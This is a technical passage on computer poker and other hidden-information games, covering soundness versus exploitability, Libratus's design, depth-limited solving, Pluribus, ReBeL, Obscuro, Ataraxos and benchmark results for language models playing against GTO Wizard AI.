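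The game is Coordinated Matching Pennies. The first player secretly chooses heads or tails. A public coin toss then sends the second player to one of two rooms, A or B, where the second player also chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. (The rooms are just a convenient picture of two information sets.)

Let $p$ be the probability that the second player chooses heads in room A, and $q$ the probability in room B. If the first player chooses heads, the expected payoff is

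$$\tfrac12(2p-1)+\tfrac12(2q-1)=p+q-1,$$

and choosing tails gives the same amount with the opposite sign. The best the first player can do is therefore $|p+q-1|$. The second player is safe whenever $p+q=1$. Choosing heads and tails equally often in both rooms works, but so does always choosing heads in A and tails in B.

Šustr and colleagues then describe PlayCache, an algorithm for the second player. It always chooses heads in whichever room it visits first and tails in the other.

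PlayCache returns heads for A and tails for B when queried in that order, and the reverse when B is queried first. Both tables satisfy $p+q=1$, so their exploitability is zero. But PlayCache always chooses heads in the first game of a match, so an opponent who knows this can also choose heads and win 1 for certain. The opponent can expect to win nothing more after that, so no single table describes both the first game and the later ones.

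The paper's alternative to exploitability is called soundness. An algorithm is $(k,\epsilon)$-sound if, in any match of at least $k$ hands and against any opponent, it can expect to earn at least as much per hand as a fixed strategy that is within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium. In terms of the worst case, if $v$ is the value of the game and $u_t$ the result of hand $t$, this requires

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n u_t\right]\ge v-\epsilon\qquad\text{for every }n\ge k.$$

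The opponent may remember everything and plan over the whole match. An algorithm that meets the condition from the first hand is called $\epsilon$-sound. PlayCache loses at most 1 in total, or an average of at most $1/n$ per game over $n$ games. It is therefore only 1-sound, but in matches of at least 1,000 games its average loss is at most 0.001 per game. For a fixed strategy, soundness and exploitability are the same.

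### How correct choices can add up to a losing strategy

Soundness is hard to check directly because the number of possible plans for the opponent grows exponentially with the length of the match. Šustr and colleagues instead ask how closely an algorithm's choices agree with an equilibrium strategy, and distinguish three levels of consistency.

| Consistency | Requirement | Guarantee in games with hidden information |
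|---|---|---|
| Local | Each choice belongs to some near-equilibrium strategy, which may be a different one each time | None |
| Global | After any match, a single near-equilibrium strategy agrees with all the choices made | The average result approaches the guarantee in very long matches |
| Strong global | One near-equilibrium strategy, the same for every possible match, agrees with all the choices | $\epsilon$-sound from the first hand |

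Coordinated Matching Pennies shows why local consistency is not enough. Suppose the second player always chooses heads in room A, as in the equilibrium with $p=1$ and $q=0$, but chooses heads half the time in room B, as in the equilibrium with $p=q=\tfrac12$. Together, these choices give $p+q-1=\tfrac12$. A first player who always chooses heads wins every time in room A and breaks even in room B, for an average of 0.5 per game. The second player loses at this average rate for as long as play continues, whereas PlayCache lost a single point.

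The same can happen with bluffing. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the first player opens with a bet a third of the time with the lowest card and always with the highest. In another, the first player never opens with a bet. A program could follow the first equilibrium when it holds the lowest card and the second when it holds the highest. All its opening bets would then be bluffs, and the opponent could call every one.

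Chess and other games without hidden information don't have this problem if every move is correct for its position, because the value of a position does not depend on what the program would have done in other positions.

Šustr and colleagues found the problem in Online Outcome Sampling, an algorithm that runs Monte Carlo CFR during play and takes extra samples of the current situation. Viliam Lisý, Marc Lanctot and Bowling introduced the algorithm in 2015 and claimed it would converge to an equilibrium strategy. Lanctot and Bowling were also among the six researchers who later showed that this claim was not enough.

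They ran the algorithm separately for each room of Coordinated Matching Pennies. After a million iterations, each run's strategy had an exploitability of about 0.001. But the program would use one run in room A and the other in room B, and this combined strategy had an exploitability of 0.17. The team had set the starting regrets so that the runs would probably approach different equilibria. The experiment shows that the problem can occur and that more computing does not necessarily fix it, but not how often it would occur without that setup.

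Global consistency prevents a loss that goes on forever, though its guarantee is of little use in poker. Let $N$ be the number of information sets at which the algorithm may have to act, and $\Delta$ the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. Šustr and colleagues proved that a globally consistent algorithm can expect to earn at least

$$v-\epsilon-\frac{N\Delta}{k}$$

per hand over $k$ hands. An opponent can profit from a situation in which the algorithm has not yet committed itself, but the algorithm then has to settle on its play there. The total cost is therefore at most $\Delta$ for each information set. For PlayCache, $N$ and $\Delta$ are both 2, so the bound allows a total loss of 4, compared with an actual loss of 1. In no-limit hold'em, $N$ is above $10^{161}$ and $\Delta$ is 400 big blinds. It would take more than $10^{165}$ hands to bring the last term down to 50 mbb/g.

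An algorithm can be sound without being consistent with one fixed strategy. Šustr and colleagues give the example of a game with three actions, all worth zero. A player who chooses a different action in each of three rounds, always in the same order, loses nothing, but no fixed strategy for a single round would reliably produce that order. They also show that an algorithm that keeps its regret low is sound in the long run, even if it changes its strategy after every hand.

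### The parts of Libratus

Šustr and colleagues name DeepStack and Libratus as the standard examples of strong global consistency. They reason that a program that re-solves safely in effect follows one near-equilibrium strategy, even if nobody knows what that strategy is. They mention only Libratus's re-solving, not its nightly additions. The published design of its other parts suggests that Libratus as a whole is not strongly globally consistent, though this is an unproven inference.

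| Part of Libratus | Depends on earlier hands? | Could one fixed strategy for a hand describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| A single blueprint, between updates | No | Yes |
| Solutions on the turn and river | Only through the blueprint | Yes, for a given blueprint |
| Random changes to bet sizes | No | Yes |
| Choice among several blueprints | Yes | No |
| Nightly additions | Yes | No |

Between updates, the blueprint gave Libratus the same probabilities every time, as Cepheus's stored strategy does. Libratus's turn and river solutions depended only on the blueprint and the current hand, so the same starting information would lead to the same solution. These solutions were fixed in the same way as DeepStack's strategy. An observer with enough computers could have written out the whole strategy for one evening's blueprint.

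However, a strategy can be fixed without being close to equilibrium. Every fixed strategy is consistent with itself, so calling one strongly consistent means little unless its $\epsilon$ is small. Libratus rounded bets in the first two rounds and used unsafe solving when it reached the turn, which the argument about safe re-solving does not cover.

**Random bet sizes.** Libratus also drew a random percentage in each hand and changed its bet sizes by that amount. This looks like a change of strategy from hand to hand, but a single strategy can include it. Suppose there are only two versions, equally likely, in which a pot-sized bet becomes 95% or 105% of the pot. With certain cards, Libratus makes this bet 60% of the time in the 95% version and 40% of the time in the 105% version, and otherwise checks. Its overall strategy with those cards is then:

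- bet 95% of the pot with probability 0.3;
- bet 105% of the pot with probability 0.2;
- check with probability 0.5.

The size of a bet shows which version Libratus is using. After a check, the 95% version has a probability of $0.2/0.5=0.4$ and the other has 0.6, so Libratus's later probabilities are the average of the two versions, weighted by 0.4 and 0.6. A single list of probabilities therefore produces exactly the same play.

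This works because Libratus drew a new number for every hand. If a player in Coordinated Matching Pennies tossed a coin before the match and then chose the same side in every game, the first game would be safe, but the opponent would know the player's choice in every later game.

Because of its nightly additions, Libratus's response to a preflop raise to 275 could depend on how often the four humans had raised to that size on earlier days. A single table of probabilities for one hand cannot represent this dependence, because Libratus could play two identical hands differently on different days. The additions could also affect play on the turn and river, because each computation there began with the blueprint's estimate of which cards the players were likely to hold. Libratus's choice among blueprints had a similar effect, since it depended partly on how the humans had been opening their hands.

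In this sense, Libratus had no fixed strategy over the match as a whole. But only a small part of its strategy changed, at most 57 added preflop sizes and the play that followed from them. One could also treat all 120,000 hands as a single game in which each information set includes the record of earlier hands. The rule for updating the blueprint would then be part of one fixed strategy for that game. The same is true of any algorithm, including PlayCache, so treating the match this way does not show how well Libratus would do against an opponent who knew the rule.

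### Could an opponent steer the additions?

The human players' bets determined what Libratus added. HPCwire's *Carnegie Mellon AI Beats Top Poker Pros* says the professionals taught Libratus about its weaknesses. An opponent who knew how Libratus chose the additions might have tried to use bets to steer it toward the wrong ones.

One way would be to keep a profitable bet out of the top three in Libratus's nightly ranking. If a profitable raise had a score of 4,000, the humans could use three other unusual raises often enough to give each a score of 5,000. They would lose little money if those raises were about as good as their normal ones. Libratus would then not improve its response to the profitable raise for at least another day, and the humans could repeat the trick the next day. This would only delay an improvement to Libratus, not make it weaker.

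A worse problem could arise with the responses that Libratus computed without a sibling, which assume that an opponent who raises always uses the same size. Suppose a player raises to 275 with every hand worth raising until Libratus has computed such a response. The player then raises to 275 with only the strongest 60% of those hands and to 250 with the rest. If "most of the time" means more than half, Libratus would keep using the response, even though the hands the player raises to 275 are now stronger on average than those it was computed for. The player could profit until Libratus stopped using it. Brown and Sandholm did not publish the exact threshold or estimate how much an opponent could gain.

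There is no sign that the professionals tried either plan. During the match, Brown and Sandholm would not explain how Libratus chose its adjustments, according to New Equipment Digest's *AI Dominance No Bluff; Beats World's Best Poker Players*. The professionals did not try to hide their profitable bets. Jason Les told the same reporter that they had found specific weaknesses in the first few days: "We attacked them and attacked them, and now they're gone." Some of these weaknesses may never have existed, since a few days of good results can easily be luck.

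Steering would not matter if no sequence of human bets could produce a version of Libratus with an exploitability above $\epsilon$. Libratus could then expect to earn at least $v-\epsilon$ in each hand, whatever had happened in earlier ones, and so at least that much per hand on average over the match. It would be $\epsilon$-sound even though its strategy kept changing. PlayCache does not meet this condition because in its first game it chooses heads in both rooms and has an exploitability of 1.

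No published theorem shows that Libratus passes the test with a small $\epsilon$. The 2D theorem bounds the loss from using estimated values when Libratus solves a subgame safely, but it takes the rest of the strategy as given. The theorem on strong global consistency applies only if an algorithm follows the same near-equilibrium strategy throughout. Neither theorem covers a blueprint that changes in response to the opponents' bets.

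## Computing during play after Libratus, 2018 to 2026: less hardware, more players and other games

Libratus solved every subgame to the end of the hand, so it needed a large blueprint for the first two rounds. Later programs also solve during play, but each calculation covers only part of the remaining hand. This lets them start solving earlier in the hand and prepare much less beforehand.

### Looking only part of the way ahead

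A chess program can stop calculating after a few moves and estimate the value of each position it has reached. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show why one value per position is not enough when players have hidden information. If either player chooses scissors, the winner gets 2 points instead of 1. At equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

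Suppose the first player chooses in secret, and a program for that player calculates only as far as this choice, using equilibrium values for the rest of the game. Those values are all zero, so the program scores always choosing paper the same as the equilibrium mix, even though always choosing paper loses 2 points a game to an opponent who switches to scissors.

Brown, Sandholm and Brandon Amos instead let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game at the point where the calculation stops. In the example, these could be always rock, always paper and always scissors. If the first player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, the opponent's three options are worth

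$$p-2s,\qquad 2s-r,\qquad 2r-2p$$

to the first player, and the opponent picks the lowest. None of them is negative only if $p\ge 2s\ge r\ge p$. This makes $r=p=2s$, which is the equilibrium mix.

The opponent must make the same choice throughout an information set, so the choice cannot depend on the program's cards. The team proved that if the opponent can choose among all deterministic strategies, the solution is part of an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the program has played an equilibrium strategy so far and knows the exact values it needs.

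Poker has far too many strategies for that, but a few options can produce many combinations because the opponent chooses separately at each information set. Ten options at 100 information sets give $10^{100}$ combinations. But the options need to be varied. If the opponent in the example could choose only between equilibrium play and always rock, always choosing paper would still look safe.

The team used this method in Modicum, a program that runs on four processor cores with 16 GB of memory. Its blueprint took 700 core hours to compute, and Modicum uses it only to estimate values, never to choose an action. Before the flop, Modicum solves to the end of the round and lets the opponent choose among ten strategies for the rest of the hand. The team generated these strategies by repeatedly computing an approximate best response to the program's latest solution. On the flop, the opponent chooses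 among the blueprint and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. From the turn on, Modicum solves to the end of the hand, as Libratus did. Modicum takes about 20 seconds per hand.

The table shows Modicum's results in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Solving with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
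| Solving with several opponent strategies | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Both wins were small. Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/g, so Modicum was probably weaker than Libratus. But Baby Tartanian8's strategy had taken about 2 million core hours to compute, and Slumbot's about 250,000.

Modicum also solves again after every bet in the first two rounds, where Libratus usually rounded the bet to a size already in its strategy, a method called action translation. A test in flop hold'em used an opening bet of 0.75 of the pot, which was missing from the program's strategy. When the opponent had only one strategy to choose at the depth limit, the program was more exploitable than with action translation. With 16 strategies to choose from, it did nearly as well as if the bet had been in its strategy from the start. The depth limit made the subgames about 10,000 times smaller than if they had continued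 to the end of the hand.

DeepStack also stopped its search before the end of the game, but training its value networks took more than a million core hours, and it has to run them again on every iteration of the search. Modicum's values don't depend on the players' ranges, so it computes each one only once. However, Modicum needs a blueprint that is already close to equilibrium.

### Pluribus and six players

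In 2019 Brown and Sandholm extended depth-limited solving to six-player no-limit hold'em with a program called Pluribus. Computing its blueprint took 12,400 core hours, about 0.4% as many as Libratus's, and they estimated that renting the computers would cost $144. During play, Pluribus needed only two processors.

Pluribus normally followed its blueprint before the flop and computed its strategy during play from the flop on. It also computed its strategy before the flop if an opponent's bet was far from any size in the blueprint. When a calculation stopped before the end of the hand, it allowed every remaining player, including Pluribus, to choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand.

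With six players, Pluribus could lose on average even if it played an exact equilibrium strategy. In a two-player game, an opponent who departs from equilibrium can only help the other player, but in a larger game the benefit may go to somebody else. Also, if each player follows a different equilibrium, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Suppose several players each pick a spot on a circle and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but if each player has a different even spacing in mind, they will probably not end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore judged Pluribus by its results against strong players.

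In one experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals. It won 48 mbb/g after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 25, so the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. In another, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won 32 mbb/g, with a standard error of 15. Together these results are good evidence that Pluribus was better than its opponents, but they are little evidence of how it would do against players who knew its strategy.

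### Learning the values by self-play

Modicum and Pluribus still relied on blueprints, which researchers had built from poker abstractions. ReBeL, which Brown, Anton Bakhtin, Adam Lerer and Qucheng Gong introduced in 2020, replaced the blueprint with a value network that learns from self-play. The network is similar to DeepStack's, but instead of training on random situations, ReBeL produces its own:

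1. It solves the next part of the game, using the network's current estimates where the calculation stops.
2. It trains the network to predict the values that this solution gives for the starting situation.
3. It moves to one of the situations where the calculation stopped and repeats the process.

Better estimates of later situations lead to better solutions of earlier ones. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, had learned from its own searches in a similar way.

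ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 ± 5 mbb/g and Baby Tartanian8 by 9 ± 4, where the margins are one standard error. It also beat Dong Kim, who had lost least to Libratus, by 165 ± 69 over 7,500 hands. Kim's true disadvantage could have been from about 30 to 300 mbb/g. Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by much more, so ReBeL was not clearly the stronger program. ReBeL's main advantage over Libratus was that it needed much less expert knowledge of poker.

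In 2023 Schmid and others published Student of Games, a single algorithm for games without hidden information (chess and Go) and games with it (heads-up no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden player). It starts with a small part of the game and alternates between solving it and adding new positions. It played both kinds of game well, though not as well as the best program for each kind. It beat Slumbot by only 7 ± 3 mbb/g and was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go.

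| Program | Prepared before play | Solves during play | Where a calculation stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Large blueprint | Mostly from the turn | End of the hand |
| Modicum (2018) | Small blueprint, for estimates only | From the first decision | End of the round at first, end of the hand from the turn |
| Pluribus (2019) | Small blueprint | Mostly from the flop | Partway through the hand at first, end of the hand later |
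| ReBeL (2020) | Value network | From the first decision | Where the network takes over |
| Student of Games (2023) | Value and move networks | From the first decision | Wherever the growing calculation has reached |

### When the subgame is too large

All these poker programs account for every combination of private cards the players might hold. In two-player hold'em, there are at most $1{,}326\times1{,}225$, or about 1.6 million, combinations. Because all bets and table cards are public, solvers can also use shortcuts that bring the amount of calculation closer to what a thousand combinations would require.

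In other games, players share much less information, and the subgame can be much larger. Zhang and Sandholm (2021) give an example in *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, in which a number is chosen at random and each player learns a little about it. Suppose one player learns that the number is 4 or 5. If it is 4, the other player knows only that it is 3 or 4. If it were 3, the first player would have learned that it was 2 or 3, and so on. The first player has only two possibilities to consider, but a subgame of the kind Libratus solved would have to include every number.

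Fog-of-war chess has this problem on a much larger scale. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) reports that a player often has a million possible positions to consider, and that the full subgame can have $10^{18}$. The paper gives an example of two very different positions, each after two moves by both sides, that belong to the same subgame. Connecting them takes nine levels of reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks.

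The 2021 method keeps only the positions that are still possible given the program's own information, and holds the program's strategy fixed in all others. This makes the subgame small enough to solve, but it can make the strategy worse.

Suppose chance picks a number from 1 to 100 and tells only the first player. Both players then secretly choose heads or tails. The second player wins a point if they match and loses one if they don't. The first player is a program whose blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time, whatever the number. If the program recomputes its play for one number and treats the other 99 as fixed, it should choose tails, because that brings the overall frequency of heads closer to 50%. But it will do this for every number, so it will always choose tails, and an opponent who also chooses tails will win every time. Šustr and colleagues studied games in which choices that are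 sensible separately add up to a losing strategy in the same way.

Zhang and Sandholm proved that a program can avoid this by adding each new solution permanently to its blueprint and using it only in later games. An opponent can then influence which parts of the blueprint improve, but cannot make the blueprint more exploitable. Libratus's nightly additions were similar, although no such proof covers them. A program can also stay safe by recomputing play only at information sets that do not affect one another in this way.

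They also proved a weaker guarantee for a program that recomputes its play everywhere. An opponent can exploit it only by departing from equilibrium, which makes the opponent exploitable too. In experiments on medium-sized games, the method always reduced exploitability, even without the extra precautions.

### Fog-of-war chess

Their 2021 program for fog-of-war chess lost to the world's highest-rated player. Its successor, Obscuro, runs on ordinary consumer hardware. On each move, it does the following:

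1. It lists every position that fits what it has seen, usually no more than a million, and picks a few hundred at random.
2. It builds a subgame from these positions and its calculations on the previous move. It leaves out positions that matter only for long chains of reasoning about what the players know.
3. It solves the subgame with a variant of CFR+ while extending it, much as Student of Games does. Stockfish, a chess engine, estimates the value of each new position as if both players could see the whole board.
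4. It picks at random from at most three of the most probable moves.

Obscuro scored 85% in 1,000 games against the 2021 program and won 97 of 100 completed games against humans of varying strength. In August 2024 it won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked player. Twenty games is a small sample, so its true chance of winning could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but it was very probably the better player.

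Zhang and Sandholm also tested Obscuro against versions of itself with one feature removed. The limit on random choice in the last step had the largest effect, with Obscuro scoring 70% against a version that mixed its moves more freely. Such a limit is a form of purification, which Lisý and Bowling had expected to make Baby Tartanian8 highly exploitable. Obscuro's test could not detect this weakness, because the other version did not try to exploit Obscuro's predictability. Like the 2021 method, Obscuro has no general guarantee of safety.

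Extra calculation improved Obscuro's play, though with diminishing returns. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56% against a version with half as much time. With 16 seconds per move, it scored 52% against a version with eight.

### Self-play with little or no search

Obscuro can still list the possible positions. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, too many to list. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a Stratego program that does not try to solve subgames.

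Ataraxos learned mainly by self-play. One network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and another predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses the prediction network to generate likely arrangements of those pieces and the move network to play out its candidate moves against them. It then adjusts its move probabilities once, as it did in training, but only for the current decision.

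Self-play can cycle between strategies in games with hidden information, because training against each strategy can produce another that beats it. The team reduced this cycling with regularisation, which limits how much the strategy can change. They began with large updates and strong regularisation, then gradually reduced both.

Ataraxos played a 20-game series in 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. It then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas an earlier industrial project had spent millions on computing without overtaking the best humans.

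Ataraxos combines learning with search, so the match does not show how much the search contributed. Self-play alone has produced a strong program for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game on a partly hidden map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for seven days on four graphics cards. The network played against its current self and learned only from whether it won or lost. The program beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play.

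Straka and colleagues cite a study by Rudolph and others in which carefully tuned learning of this general kind matched or beat CFR-based methods on standard test games. Researchers could measure exploitability in those games, but Stratego and Generals.io are far too large for that, so the match results show only that strong humans did not find a reliable way to win.

Search is still important in fog-of-war chess and in two-player no-limit hold'em. The fog-of-war chess program Obscuro gets its strength from search during play and an evaluation borrowed from ordinary chess. In hold'em, Modicum beat two programs when it used search but lost to both when it played only its blueprint. The strongest hold'em program with published results in 2026 also computes its strategy during play.

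### No-limit hold'em in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have solved heads-up no-limit hold'em or published a tight upper bound on any program's exploitability in the full game. Researchers still compute exact exploitability only for small games or parts of the full game.

*Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) used two turn subgames that Brown and Sandholm had released from Libratus. A language model scored private cards on several strategic features, and cards with similar scores were grouped together. With 100 groups, the resulting strategies were 62% less exploitable than those produced by grouping cards by expected strength, but with 20 groups they were 28% more exploitable. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a program that deviates from equilibrium to exploit its opponents and calculates the most each new strategy could lose. It does this only in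 games small enough to solve.

The strongest program with published results is probably GTO Wizard AI, owned by a company that sells poker training. It learned by self-play and combines neural networks with equilibrium calculations during the hand, which makes it closer to DeepStack and ReBeL than to Libratus. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, report that it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands in 2022. If the ±41 is one standard error, as its size suggests, the true advantage is probably between roughly 115 and 275 mbb/g.

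ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 45 mbb/g, and Student of Games had beaten it by 7 mbb/g. These smaller margins suggest that GTO Wizard AI is stronger than both, although Slumbot may have changed between the matches. Libratus is harder to compare because Brown and Sandholm did not release it. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company, say that GTO Wizard AI's exploitability is close to zero, but they give no figure.

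### Language models at the table

The company also lets researchers test their own programs against GTO Wizard AI. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues reported results for general language models playing without poker software. Each model played 5,000 hands, and the results were corrected for luck.

| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −160 ± 30 |
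| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −178 ± 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 151 |
| Folding every hand | −646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 |

GPT-4 would have lost much less by folding every hand. (Always folding lost less than the usual 750 mbb/g, probably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folded first as dealer.) GPT-5.3, released less than three years after GPT-4, lost about as much as Slumbot, which had won the last annual program competition, in 2018. That loss was still more than three times what professionals consider a sizable margin.

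Some of the mistakes were very basic. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) quotes a case where Claude Opus 4.6 held a four, with two more fours on the table, but described its cards as a king and a queen with "no pair". The models were also slow. GPT-5.4 took nearly eight minutes per hand and cost about 38 cents.

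The results probably understate how exploitable these models are. When GPT-5.3 was not the dealer and faced a raise before the flop, it reraised only with its very best hands and called with nearly everything else. An opponent who noticed this could fold to the reraises with most hands. But GTO Wizard AI, like Cepheus, plays the same strategy against everyone, so it does not exploit such patterns.

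Li and colleagues then gave language models a detailed set of rules written by experienced poker players. For each decision, ordinary software picked out the relevant rules and narrowed the choice to a few reasonable actions. The model then chose among these. In tests from April and May 2026, each lasting at least 5,000 hands, the results against GTO Wizard AI were:

| Model | Without the rules (mbb/g) | With the rules (mbb/g) |
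|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| No language model | not applicable | −132 ± 19 |

These margins are one standard error. GPT-5.5's improvement is unlikely to be luck, but Claude Opus 4.7's could be. Software that took the first action the rules suggested did as well as GPT-5.5 without the rules. GPT-5.5 with the rules did better than either, so its judgement improved on the rules' first suggestion.

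Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a tournament in which language models play heads-up no-limit hold'em against each other. The tournament can rank the models but cannot show how close any of them is to equilibrium. Models released since the tests against GTO Wizard AI may already lose less to it.
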